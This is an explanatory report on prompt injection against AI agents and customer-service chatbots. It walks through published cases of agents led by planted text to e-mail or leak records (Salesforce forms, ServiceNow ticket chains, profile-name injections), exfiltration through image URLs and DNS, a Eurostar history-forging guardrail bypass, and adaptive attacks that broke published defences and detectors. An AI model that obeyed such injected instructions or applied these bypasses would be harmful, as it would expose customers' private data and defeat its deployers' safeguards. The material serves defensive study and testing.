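Capsule published its findings on the day it announced its launch and $7 million in funding, as Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) reports. Capsule called ShareLeak "critical" in the announcement, but Microsoft scored it 7.5 out of 10, which counts as "high". The flaw itself is real. Its entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dates from January, almost three months before the launch, and Microsoft has fixed it.

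PipeLeak affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Many companies have a public web form where potential customers leave their details, and each submission becomes a record known as a lead. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) notes that the form accepted any text from people who hadn't logged in. The injected instruction stayed in the lead until an employee asked the agent to review it. The agent then called a function named "GetLeadsInformation" and e-mailed the results to the attacker. In Capsule's demonstration, one form submission was enough to extract many leads at once. Security Boulevard reports that Salesforce has patched the flaw. CSO Online, however, mentions a patch only for ShareLeak and reports that Salesforce attributed PipeLeak to how customers configure the agent.

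Researchers have used the same Salesforce form in several attacks. The Hacker News (2025) reported on one called ForcedLeak, in which the security company Noma put the injection in the form's description field. Willison explains in *ForcedLeak* that the injection told the agent to collect other leads' e-mail addresses and add a picture to its answer, with the e-mail addresses in the picture's URL. To display the picture, the employee's browser had to request it from the attacker's server, and the request contained the e-mail addresses.

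Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* describes SalesBleed, an attack that Zenity published in September 2026. The attack also began with the public form and could extract company names and deal sizes. A Salesforce safeguard removed untrusted web addresses from the agent's output, but the attack got round it by using the domain name system (DNS), which computers consult to find a website's server. An attacker who runs the server that answers lookups for a domain can receive data as part of the name being looked up. Salesforce closed this route on 18 August 2026, about two months after Zenity reported it.

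The agents in PipeLeak, ForcedLeak and SalesBleed worked for a company's staff, not directly for its customers. The attacks are relevant to customer service because the text came from the public and the agents had access to customer records. They also expose a weakness in checking the identity of whoever is using the agent. In PipeLeak, the user was an employee who was probably entitled to read many leads. A database that filtered rows by the employee's identity would have returned all of those leads to the agent, even though a stranger had written the instruction to fetch them. Under the rule that David C quotes, the agent's privileges would have dropped to the stranger's as soon as it processed the form.

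Limiting the tools of the agent that processes a form may not be enough either, if that agent can pass work to others. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, tested this on ServiceNow, a platform many companies use for support tickets. He added a line to a ticket asking any AI agent to e-mail him sensitive data from someone else's ticket. The agent that processed the ticket had a simple job, such as sorting tickets by category, but it followed the instruction by calling on one agent that could read customer records and another that could send e-mail. ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as designed. The reachable data in such a system includes everything any agent in the group can fetch.

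### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the combination of features that makes this kind of theft possible:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

An AI system can leak private data to an attacker if it has access to that data, accepts content from outsiders and can send information to them. Taking away any one of these prevents the theft. Zenity's replica had access to Salesforce records, accepted e-mail from anyone and could send e-mail to anyone. If it had been able to write only to the company's own representatives, the third message would not have brought the records back to the attacker.

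Willison warns people who use AI tools with their own data that someone else could attack them. In a customer-service chat, the attacker may be the user. Customer 5's message is then the untrusted content, and the chatbot's reply carries the data out. Every customer-service chatbot has to accept messages from strangers and answer them, so giving it access to private data completes the trifecta. Tenable's travel agent leaked card details in its ordinary replies, so removing its ability to send e-mail or display links would not have prevented the leak.

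When the attacker isn't in the chat, the reply goes to someone else, so the attacker needs another way to get the data. An e-mail tool is the obvious route, but a web address in the reply can also work. The injection makes the model put private data into the address of a link, and the data reaches the attacker's server when someone clicks. A picture is more dangerous than a link if the chat window loads it automatically, because nobody has to click. Discussing an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office staff, Willison (2025) wrote that he had already seen attacks of this type in a dozen products. Companies may also overlook some routes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* includes a flaw in which the assistant created documents containing web addresses, and Microsoft's own background software opened them.

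The trifecta explains how attackers steal data, but they can change or delete data without all three of its parts. Pedro and colleagues deleted a table, and Tenable's researchers gave themselves a free trip, without needing to get any data out. Untrusted content and permission to change records are enough for this kind of damage.

The bookshop's lookup build can return only customer 5's own orders to her, so she cannot use it to see anyone else's. But her own orders can still leak if the bookshop also lets the model read book reviews and its chat window displays pictures from any website. Suppose an attacker posts a review with an injection in it, and customer 5 asks what other readers thought of the book. The model processes the review, calls `order_status` and adds a picture to its reply, with her order details in the picture's address. Her browser requests the picture from the attacker's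 server, which receives the details in the request.

The server used the correct customer number, and the database returned only customer 5's orders. A check on whose records the chatbot had fetched would find nothing wrong, because customer 5 was entitled to see every row fetched. The lookup build still limits the damage, since each conversation can expose only one customer's orders. In the SQL build, the same review could also expose other customers' orders.

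## Model susceptibility, how it is reduced and measured

An injection gets no further than the second step of the bookshop's chain if the model keeps following the developer's instructions. Susceptibility is the probability that a given model follows injected text under a stated attack. In the SQL build, it is the probability that a planted review, or a message from customer 5, causes the model to write a query for someone else's rows.

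A measurement of susceptibility has to include the attack used, because the same model can perform very differently in different settings. VentureBeat compared two results that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a coding test, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer by clicking and typing on the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered that second figure to 57.1%.

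### How training lowers it

The earliest defences were instructions in the prompt. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), developers in the days of GPT-3.5 added a short line that switched a feature off, and attackers soon learned to type a line that switched it back on. Developers then wrote longer prompts, and later began marking which text the model should trust. Spotlighting, from 2024, separates trusted from untrusted text with special delimiters and tells the model how to treat each. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request comes last in the model's input. Microsoft still uses spotlighting as one of several defences, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

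The bookshop could add such marks without help from the model provider. It would still depend on the model to respect them, so providers also train the model itself.

One kind of training teaches the model to rank instructions by their source. The developer's system prompt outranks the user's messages, and text in a tool result has no authority. The provider trains the model on conversations in which instructions of different rank conflict, and rewards output that follows the higher-ranked one. This addresses the false claim of identity that defeated Pedro and colleagues' privacy rule. It can't help if the developer forgot to write the rule, because then there is no conflict. It also requires the model to recognise the source of each piece of text, which the role-confusion study found models do unreliably.

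Providers and researchers also train models on examples of attacks. Two published methods, StruQ (2024) and MetaSecAlign (2025), generate attacks with a mixture of hand-written rules and automated optimisation, and train the model to carry on with its original task. This approach has a weakness already seen in image recognition. Nasr and colleagues point out that training image recognition models on attacks prepared in advance failed as soon as attackers tried something new. The only version that gave meaningful protection searched for new attacks against the current model throughout training.

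OpenAI now does something similar with GPT-Red, a model it trained through self-play to attack other models, with rewards for the attacks it found. OpenAI trains its main models to resist GPT-Red's attacks while still completing legitimate tasks. It tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in an internal copy of a public competition on indirect injection. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

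### One attempt and many

Researchers estimate susceptibility with the attack success rate. A low rate can be misleading, because an attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an attack on the bookshop's chatbot works once in a thousand attempts, so p is 0.1%. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After 3,000 attempts, that chance rises to about 95%. A script can easily send that many messages, and in the SQL build a single success could return the whole customer table.

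The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt, which is rarely true. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

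Averaging across scenarios explains much of such a gap. If an attack always works in one of ten test scenarios and never works in the other nine, the average success rate for a single attempt is 10%. Fifteen attempts in each scenario still succeed only in the first, so the rate stays at 10%, though the formula predicts 79%. Repetition does help an attacker a great deal in scenarios where each attempt has a small chance of success.

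An attacker who learns from failures can make later attempts more likely to succeed than the first. For example, if the chatbot's refusal reveals which phrase triggered it, the attacker can leave that phrase out of the next message. Test reports therefore need to state how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could revise them. It also helps to know in how many scenarios an attack succeeded at least once, because a 1% success rate could mean that every scenario has a small weakness or that a few have a large one.

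### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

The easiest test to run replays a list of known attacks. It can check whether an update has reopened an old weakness, but models soon reach the top of the scale. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update, the new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 out of 1 against known injections in "connectors", which link the model to outside services. OpenAI dropped this test from its next report because recent models all scored too high for it to be useful in comparing them.

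Adaptive attacks are much harder to withstand. Nasr and colleagues, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, demonstrated this by attacking 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced them had reported attack success rates near zero.

The team's attacks all used the same loop, which produces candidate attacks, tries them on the target, scores the results and uses the scores to produce better candidates. They ran the loop in four ways:

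- Gradient methods calculate from the model's internals which change of wording would help most. The researchers found these unreliable for text.
- In reinforcement learning, a second language model proposes attacks, and training adjusts that model towards whatever scores well.
- Search keeps the best candidates from each round and has a language model write variations on them.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, took part in an online competition.

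The researchers tested spotlighting and prompt sandwiching on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent encounters injections while doing simulated office tasks. The benchmark's own fixed attacks had a success rate as low as 1%, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

The trained defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. In every case the researchers tested against StruQ, a reinforcement learning attack made the model print a set phrase instead of doing its task. Most of the successful attacks on the trained models imitated a system-level prompt.

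The other injection defences were stand-alone filters, which attacks bypassed between 71% and over 90% of the time, and two methods that rely on a secret. MELON, one of the two secret-based methods, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the model makes the same tool calls again, those results must contain an injection, and MELON raises an alarm. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of how MELON works. The rate rose to 95% when an attacker with that knowledge made the injection conditional, so that it had no effect during a summary.

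Many of the successful injections weren't obviously hostile. Attackers often presented the harmful action as a step that policy required before the user's task could go ahead. Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, doesn't stop this kind of attack, because the harmful action appears necessary to fulfil that request.

People were better attackers than the software. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. In OpenAI's later comparison, GPT-Red did better than people, but it was built specifically for attacks with a large laboratory's resources, and the two comparisons used different targets.

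These success rates don't predict how often attacks on a shop's chatbot would succeed, because the researchers assumed plenty of computing power and, for the filters, let the attacker see the filter's confidence score. They wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, however much effort it took, and they warn against comparing the defences because the tests differed. They did show that a success rate near zero on a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. An attacker who guesses which model the bookshop uses can also buy access to the same model and practise on it without the shop seeing.

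### What the developers report

Developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Anthropic defines prompt injection there as a malicious instruction hidden in a tool result, so all the figures are for indirect injection.

Two of Anthropic's tests use Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. A third uses attacks by professional testers on a model that operates a web browser. Anthropic ran each test with and without its safeguards. In the coding and computer use tests, the safeguards are probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, the safeguard is auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

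Gray Swan built the fourth test with the UK and US government AI institutes and several developers. It draws on a competition in which people attacked leading models. Anthropic selected 1,130 of the attacks that had worked across several models. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from the same source for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and added its own tests with GPT-Red. The Opus 5 figures below are for the model with extended thinking, in which it generates reasoning before it acts.

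| Model and test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | off | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | probes | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | off | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | probes | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
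| Opus 5, browser | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | off | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | auto mode | none |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan (1,130 attacks) | up to 15 per scenario | off | 0.2% at one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan (1,810 attacks) | up to 15 per scenario | on | 8.5% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-Red indirect | averaged per attempt | not stated | 0.21% |
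| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-Red direct | averaged per attempt | not stated | 0.01% |

The Opus 5 and Astra results in the two Gray Swan rows aren't directly comparable because the attacks were different. Both cards also include GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. Attacks on Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time with Anthropic's selection and 27.0% with OpenAI's, so OpenAI's larger set may be harder.

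Comparisons within one card are more reliable, and they show large improvements. Attacks on Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, succeeded in 7.03% of the coding attempts and 31.5% of the browser attempts without safeguards. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded less than a third as often against Astra as against Sol. In OpenAI's indirect injection test, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra.

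Some of that improvement may be specific to the tests. In the coding test, Gray Swan's attacker had been tuned on the same scenarios against older models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5, so it may miss weaknesses that only the new model has. People found the Gray Swan competition attacks by adapting, but the test uses a fixed list of them. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train Astra and to grade it, so Astra is tested against the kind of attacker it was trained on. When Anthropic published the Opus 5 card, it was still setting up a bug bounty, in which outsiders attack the live model for rewards. The card's figures therefore don't yet include the kind of human attackers who did best in Nasr and colleagues' study.

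The coding result also illustrates the earlier point about repetition. If every attempt on Opus 5 had the same 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts would break about 27 of the 40 scenarios. They broke 13, so the weakness was concentrated in a minority of scenarios. The average therefore understates the risk for a company whose chatbot resembles one of those 13.

Newer or more capable models aren't always more resistant to prompt injection. Attacks on Anthropic's Mythos 5 succeeded in only 0.45% of coding attempts but in 29.7% of browser attempts, nearly as high a rate as for Opus 4.8. With auto mode on, no browser attack on Mythos 5 succeeded. A company that bought access to the model alone would face the 29.7% rate unless it built safeguards comparable to auto mode.

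### Two tests in which every attempt failed

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on 72 indirect-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Anthropic commissioned the study. Willison (2026) reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on.

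This result reflects the model and the classifier together. Anthropic's own figures suggest that the classifier isn't perfect by itself. In a separate experiment, the company swapped a clearly dangerous command into the work of 1,053 paid testers to see whether they would approve it. Only 13.6% refused, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands. In the injection test, the model may have ignored most of the attacks before the classifier had anything to block, but the combined result doesn't show how much each contributed.

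In the other test, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant running on Opus 4.6 an e-mail address and a file containing a secret, and invited the public to make it reveal the secret. Willison (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that nobody had succeeded after about 6,000 attempts by some 2,000 people.

No successes in n attempts doesn't mean that the success rate is zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the largest rate p at which a run of n failures would still happen 5% of the time:

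(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The bound is about 0.4% for 720 attempts and about 0.05% for 6,000. Both are low, but at a true rate of 0.05% an attacker would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 1,400 attempts.

The bounds hold only if the attempts are independent, and in both tests they weren't. Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. A model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again, so ten runs of the same attack add much less information than ten different attacks would. If all ten runs of each scenario had the same result, the test would amount to 72 attempts and the bound would rise to about 4%.

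*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes the first 4,000 messages in the e-mail challenge, which came from 1,600 senders, one of whom sent 20 variations of a message in four minutes. The assistant kept a memory from one e-mail to the next. Around the 500th, it recorded that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. After a few hundred attacks it also began to skip messages that looked similar to earlier ones, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Many of the attempts therefore reached an assistant that earlier messages had already alerted to attacks, whereas a customer-service chatbot normally starts each conversation without such a warning.

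Counting each of the 2,000 people as a single attempt would raise the bound to 0.15%, but would still assume that they were a fair sample of attackers. Irarrázaval noted that most attempts were single messages, and he thought that a patient attacker who exchanged 20 e-mails with the assistant would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once. The bound applies to the average attempt, whereas a company has to worry about the best attack anyone will find. Attacks on the same model, Opus 4.6, succeeded in up to 78.6% of cases when it operated a computer through its screen.

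Willison takes the results as evidence that training has made injection much harder. He still advises against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims for auto mode. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley discusses an August 2026 report of a way to bypass auto mode. The report's evidence comes from samples of five runs, and the bypass used a planted program file that the agent ran by mistake.

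### From coding agents to customer service

Most of these figures come from agents that write code, browse the web or operate a computer. The bookshop's chatbot differs from these agents in some ways that make it more susceptible and in others that make it less so.

The simplest attacker is a customer who types into the chat. The closest published figures are OpenAI's rates for direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.01% in the Astra card. TechRepublic cautions that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in a working product. At 0.01% per independent attempt, an attacker would need about 7,000 messages for an even chance of success. A shop could make that impractical by limiting how fast one account can send messages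 and investigating accounts that keep failing. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own tests, in which the attacker can practise on the exact scenario and nobody notices the failures.

OpenAI's direct test measures whether the user can override a higher-ranking instruction, so even a model with a perfect score could grant an over-broad request, like the one for order 20417, if the developer had written no rule against it.

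The target in Irarrázaval's challenge was also unusually easy to protect. The secret was in one named file, the assistant never had a reason to reveal it, and the 15-line prompt put it off limits. The bookshop's chatbot has to give order details to the right customers, so such a simple rule wouldn't work there. A classifier like the one in auto mode would have the same difficulty, because a query for another customer's order doesn't look as dangerous as a command to delete a programmer's files.

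Cost is another reason for doubt, because customer-service chatbots handle many short conversations and a company has good reason to run them on a smaller, cheaper model than the best-known ones. Irarrázaval suspected that his challenge would have gone differently on a weaker model, and said he would like to test some.

The evidence conflicts on whether smaller models are more susceptible. Anthropic tested the three versions of GPT-5.6 on its selection of Gray Swan attacks. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, the most capable version, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against the small Luna. OpenAI's own indirect tests reversed the order, with Sol at 3.77%, Terra at 3.32% and Luna at 2.94%. The difference in attacks may fully explain the conflict, but the scoring could also contribute. OpenAI averaged over single attempts, while Gray Swan's measure counts a failure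 if any of 15 attempts worked. If Luna's failures were spread over many scenarios and Sol's were concentrated in a few, Luna could do better on average but worse after 15 attempts.

Results for Anthropic's models are also mixed. Sonnet 5, which costs less than Opus 5, was more resistant in the coding test and in the browser without safeguards, where attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts. It was less resistant in computer use, where the attack success rate was 2.25%, and against Gray Swan's attacks, where the rate was 5.9% within 15 attempts. Size alone is evidently a poor guide to resistance, and a company can't assume that a result for a provider's flagship model applies to the cheaper one it bought.

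Direct tests of customer-service chatbots on current models are scarce. Pedro and colleagues' experiments come closest in design, but their models date from 2023. *How well do today's frontier and small LLMs defend their system prompts* is more recent, but it is an unreviewed leaderboard that averages over only three scenarios, so its figures are rough. It scores models separately for resisting injection and for protecting personal data, with 1 as a perfect defence. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 0.87 for personal data, the same as the much larger Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 scored 0.95 for injection but 0.67 for personal data. If that gap holds up, a good injection score is weak evidence that a chatbot will protect customers' data.

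The leaderboard also reports that the gap between the strongest and weakest models, 0.91 against 0.50 overall, disappeared once software had tuned the system prompt for each model. This could help a company with a cheap model, since it controls its own prompt, but a tuned prompt may not withstand adaptive attacks. RPO, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, also used software to optimise a prompt against known attacks. It was designed to stop jailbreaks, and their adaptive attack on it succeeded 98% of the time.

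## Guardrails that check what enters and leaves the model

The bookshop can't retrain the model it buys, but it can inspect the text that enters and leaves it. *AgentGuardian* (2026) lists products for this, such as Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Lakera Guard and LLM Guard. Some look for attacks, while others remove personal data or keep the conversation to permitted topics. Developers call all of these guardrails, and often use the same word for a sentence they have added to the system prompt.

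### Four kinds of guardrail

The easiest guardrail to add is a rule in the system prompt, such as an instruction never to discuss another customer's order. The rule can apply to everything in the model's input, including rows from the database, but it works only if the model follows it. Kaya and colleagues found that strictly worded system prompts could stop visitors from using a shop's chatbot for unrelated work, such as writing code, but gave limited protection when an attacker tried to make the chatbot call a tool with arguments the attacker had chosen.

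Pattern filters search text for particular words or sequences of characters. They are fast and always give the same result for the same text, but they miss anything the developer didn't list. In an experiment in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), an automated attacker detected that the application blocked requests mentioning the "system prompt" and made more progress by calling it something else.

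A trained classifier is a model, usually a small one, that has learned from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. It scores each new text, and the application blocks any text that scores above a threshold. A classifier can catch wording that nobody listed, but it may also learn to associate harmless words with attacks. *InjecGuard* (2024) showed that two leading classifiers treated the word "ignore" as a sign of an attack. Such a classifier could flag a customer who writes "Please ignore my last message, I've found the parcel".

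The remaining kind of guardrail is a second language model that acts as a judge. The developer tells it what to look for, and unlike a pattern filter, it can take context into account. Pedro and colleagues, for instance, used one to inspect query results before the chatbot's own model processed them. The judge is still a language model processing hostile text, so an attacker can try to manipulate it too.

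It makes sense to have a separate model check for injections. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested 16 models on detecting injections in web pages and used 15 of them as agents carrying out tasks on such pages. Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection during a task. A model's ability to detect injections is therefore poor evidence that it will resist them as the chatbot.

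### Validating an order number, judging a message

Input validation, which web developers used long before chatbots had language models, means testing a value against fixed requirements for its type, length and permitted values. If the bookshop's model can call a function with an order-number field, the server can accept only exactly five digits, so the field can't contain an instruction. In a tool that changes a delivery method, the server can accept only "standard" or "express".

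This works because the developer knows in advance what every acceptable value looks like, which isn't possible for a customer's message. The server can check that the message is text and limit its length. The limit helps somewhat, because Deep and colleagues' attacker sometimes succeeded by burying the developer's instructions under a large volume of other text. But a request for someone else's order may be shorter than most honest questions. To block it by its content, the application has to judge what the message means (semantic filtering), and it will sometimes be wrong.

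Validation has a limit of its own, since a correct format doesn't show whose order it is.

Two flaws in 1millionbot's chatbot Millie illustrate the difference. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described both in *Multiple vulnerabilities in 1millionbot Millie chatbot* (2026). One, CVE-2026-4399, was a prompt injection flaw. An attacker could phrase a question so that the answer "true" led the model to carry out an added instruction. This bypassed the chatbot's restrictions and let the attacker use 1millionbot's resources or OpenAI account for other tasks. The official US record, NIST's *CVE-2026-4399 Detail*, has the same description and doesn't mention customer records.

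The other flaw, CVE-2026-4400, did expose other people's data, and it required no injection. Anyone who put another user's conversation number into a web request could read that person's private chat. The server needed to check that the conversation belonged to the person requesting it. Checking the number's format wouldn't have helped, because the number was genuine.

INCIBE scored the injection 8.7 out of 10. It scored the exposed conversations 7.0, partly because an attacker had to obtain the conversation number first. Companies that compare only the scores could easily fix the wrong flaw first. INCIBE also states that version 3.6.0 fixed both flaws, but MITRE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in 1millionbot Millie chatbot* (2026), the register's entry for the injection, lists that version as affected.

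### An injection in the customer's name

A guardrail can work well on the text it receives and still miss an attack that arrives by another route. In April 2026, the security company Praetorian described an example from its test of a client's customer-service system in *Bypassing LLM Supervisor Agents Through Indirect Prompt Injection*. One model chatted with customers, while a second, the supervisor, inspected their messages for injections and consistently blocked the testers' attacks.

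The testers then put an injection into fields of their own user profile, such as the name. When they got the chatbot to look up the profile, its model followed the hidden instructions. The supervisor did not detect the attack because the chat message was harmless and the supervisor didn't inspect profile data. Under this report's definitions, this is indirect injection, even though the attacker and the customer were the same person.

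Praetorian doesn't name the client or give a success rate, and it sells this kind of testing. The case therefore shows that the route existed, but not how reliable it was. The design error is easy to make because developers tend to think of a profile as the company's own data, even though the customer typed it.

Praetorian recommends inspecting the complete input the model will process. This closes the gap in coverage but makes detection harder, because the injection may be one line in a long text. *MUZZLE* (2026) tested several detectors on 817 captures of web browser content that contained injections, and detection rates were low. Some did better when they received only the injected text, catching up to 60%. The developers of all the detectors had reported near-perfect results in their own tests.

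It may therefore be better to check each field separately before adding it to the model's input. Ordinary validation can also help. A name field that accepts at most 60 characters, and only letters, spaces, hyphens and apostrophes, leaves an attacker much less room than one that accepts a paragraph, though a short instruction would still fit. The bookshop can't restrict its delivery notes so tightly, because customers need them to explain where to leave a parcel.

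### The Eurostar chatbot

Eurostar's chatbot had a guardrail on chat messages, but customers could change the text after the guardrail had checked it. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes at length from Donald's report for Pen Test Partners, which describes four connected flaws.

The customer's browser sent the whole conversation to the server with every new message. When a message passed the guardrail, the server could issue a cryptographic signature for it, a code that lets the server confirm later that it approved the message. The server then verified only the signature on the latest message. Donald could get round the guardrail in three steps:

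1. He sent a harmless message, which passed the check and received a valid signature.
2. He edited an earlier message in his browser's copy of the conversation, replacing it with an injection.
3. He sent the conversation back with the harmless message last. The server verified that message and passed the entire history to the model.

Donald extracted the system prompt and the name of the underlying model this way. The system prompt instructed the model to format its answers in HTML, the code that web pages are written in, so that it could include links. The chat window ran whatever HTML the model returned. He could therefore make the chatbot send code to his browser, although he kept to harmless examples.

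The last flaw was in ordinary input validation. Each conversation and message was supposed to have a long, unique identifier, but the server also accepted values such as "1" and "hello". Donald thought that if an attacker could reuse another customer's conversation identifier, the server might replay the attacker's code in that customer's chat. He didn't test whether this would work.

A Eurostar spokesperson told City AM that the flaws exposed no customer records because the chatbot had no access to other systems (*Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*). Pen Test Partners first reported the flaws on 11 June 2025 and got no answer for nearly a month. Eurostar changed its reporting process in the meantime, lost track of the report and at one point suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail. It fixed the flaws before Donald published his account in December.

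The developer mldangelo, who works on the language-model testing tool Promptfoo, argues that most of this wasn't a vulnerability. The chatbot had no tools and no private data, so someone who got past the guardrail could only make a public help bot produce different text. On this view, the HTML flaw needed fixing but was minor, since Donald had attacked only his own browser. The bypass would have mattered if the guardrail had been used to control what each user could do.

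That is a fair account of the damage, and Donald didn't consider the flaws very serious. But the same weakness would be serious if a company connected the chatbot to bookings and relied on the guardrail to protect them. The weakness is also common. Kaya and colleagues found eight plug-ins, used on about 8,000 sites, that kept the history in the browser, and none of them checked whether anyone had altered it. An attacker could also add messages labelled as coming from the system. Forged histories made it three to eight times easier to get unintended behaviour from the chatbots. The developers of the most widely used plug-in have since released fixes.

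A company can avoid the problem by keeping the history on its own server. If it has to leave the history in the browser, it needs to verify each message's content, role and place in the conversation. Otherwise an attacker could rearrange messages that the server had approved separately.

### How well detectors work

A guardrail that receives all the right text must still distinguish attacks from harmless text. Its detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Lowering its threshold for flagging text raises both rates, so neither means much without the other.

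Detectors usually do worse in other people's tests than in their developers' own. Meta reported that its PromptGuard classifier caught 71% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%. *PromptShield* (2025), which introduced a competing detector, found that PromptGuard caught 12.8% at the same false-positive rate. At its standard threshold, PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.9%.

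Fomin (2026) offers an explanation in *When Benchmarks Lie*. He trained and tested classifiers using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. The standard test takes its training and test examples from the same datasets, but Fomin also tested classifiers on a dataset left out of training. He compared the results using AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random attack higher than a random harmless text. AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher on the standard test than on the stricter one. A classifier could also identify which dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy. A detector can therefore score well on the standard test by learning the style of a dataset full of attacks without learning what an attack is.

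Guardrails have particular difficulty with harmless text that resembles an attack. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested LLM Guard on examples chosen to pose this problem. LLM Guard caught no attacks when its threshold was set for a 1% false-positive rate, and 0.29% of them when it was set for 5%.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors for the same problem, using 1,472 harmless prompts, many of them about computer security. One detector scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a standard test for F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged texts that are attacks, but it flagged about a third of the harmless prompts that came from public collections. Shire and Kim then tried every threshold on the three detectors they had trained themselves, and none could keep F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of those prompts. Extra training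 on harmless prompts that resemble attacks almost solved the problem for prompts the researchers had written, but not for those from outside sources.

Shire and Kim chose difficult prompts, so a bookshop shouldn't expect to block a third of its customers. They also tested only single messages in English and took their attacks from a fixed list. *BrowseSafe++* used real web pages and took most of its injections from live sites. The best general-purpose model it tested as a detector flagged between 13.82% and 15.10% of harmless pages, depending on the page format, which is better but still troublesome.

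Some newer guard models raise fewer false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several on harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. When prompts contained three such words, false-positive rates ranged from zero for the developers' own LLaDA-Guard to 10.62% for Granite. The test contained no attacks, so a detector that never flagged anything would also have scored perfectly.

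### One million messages

Because attacks are rare compared with honest questions, even a detector with a 1% false-positive rate can flag far more honest questions than attacks. Suppose the bookshop receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are malicious, and buys a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector would be expected to flag 95 malicious messages and 9,999 honest ones.

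| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious messages | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 honest messages | 9,999 | 989,901 |

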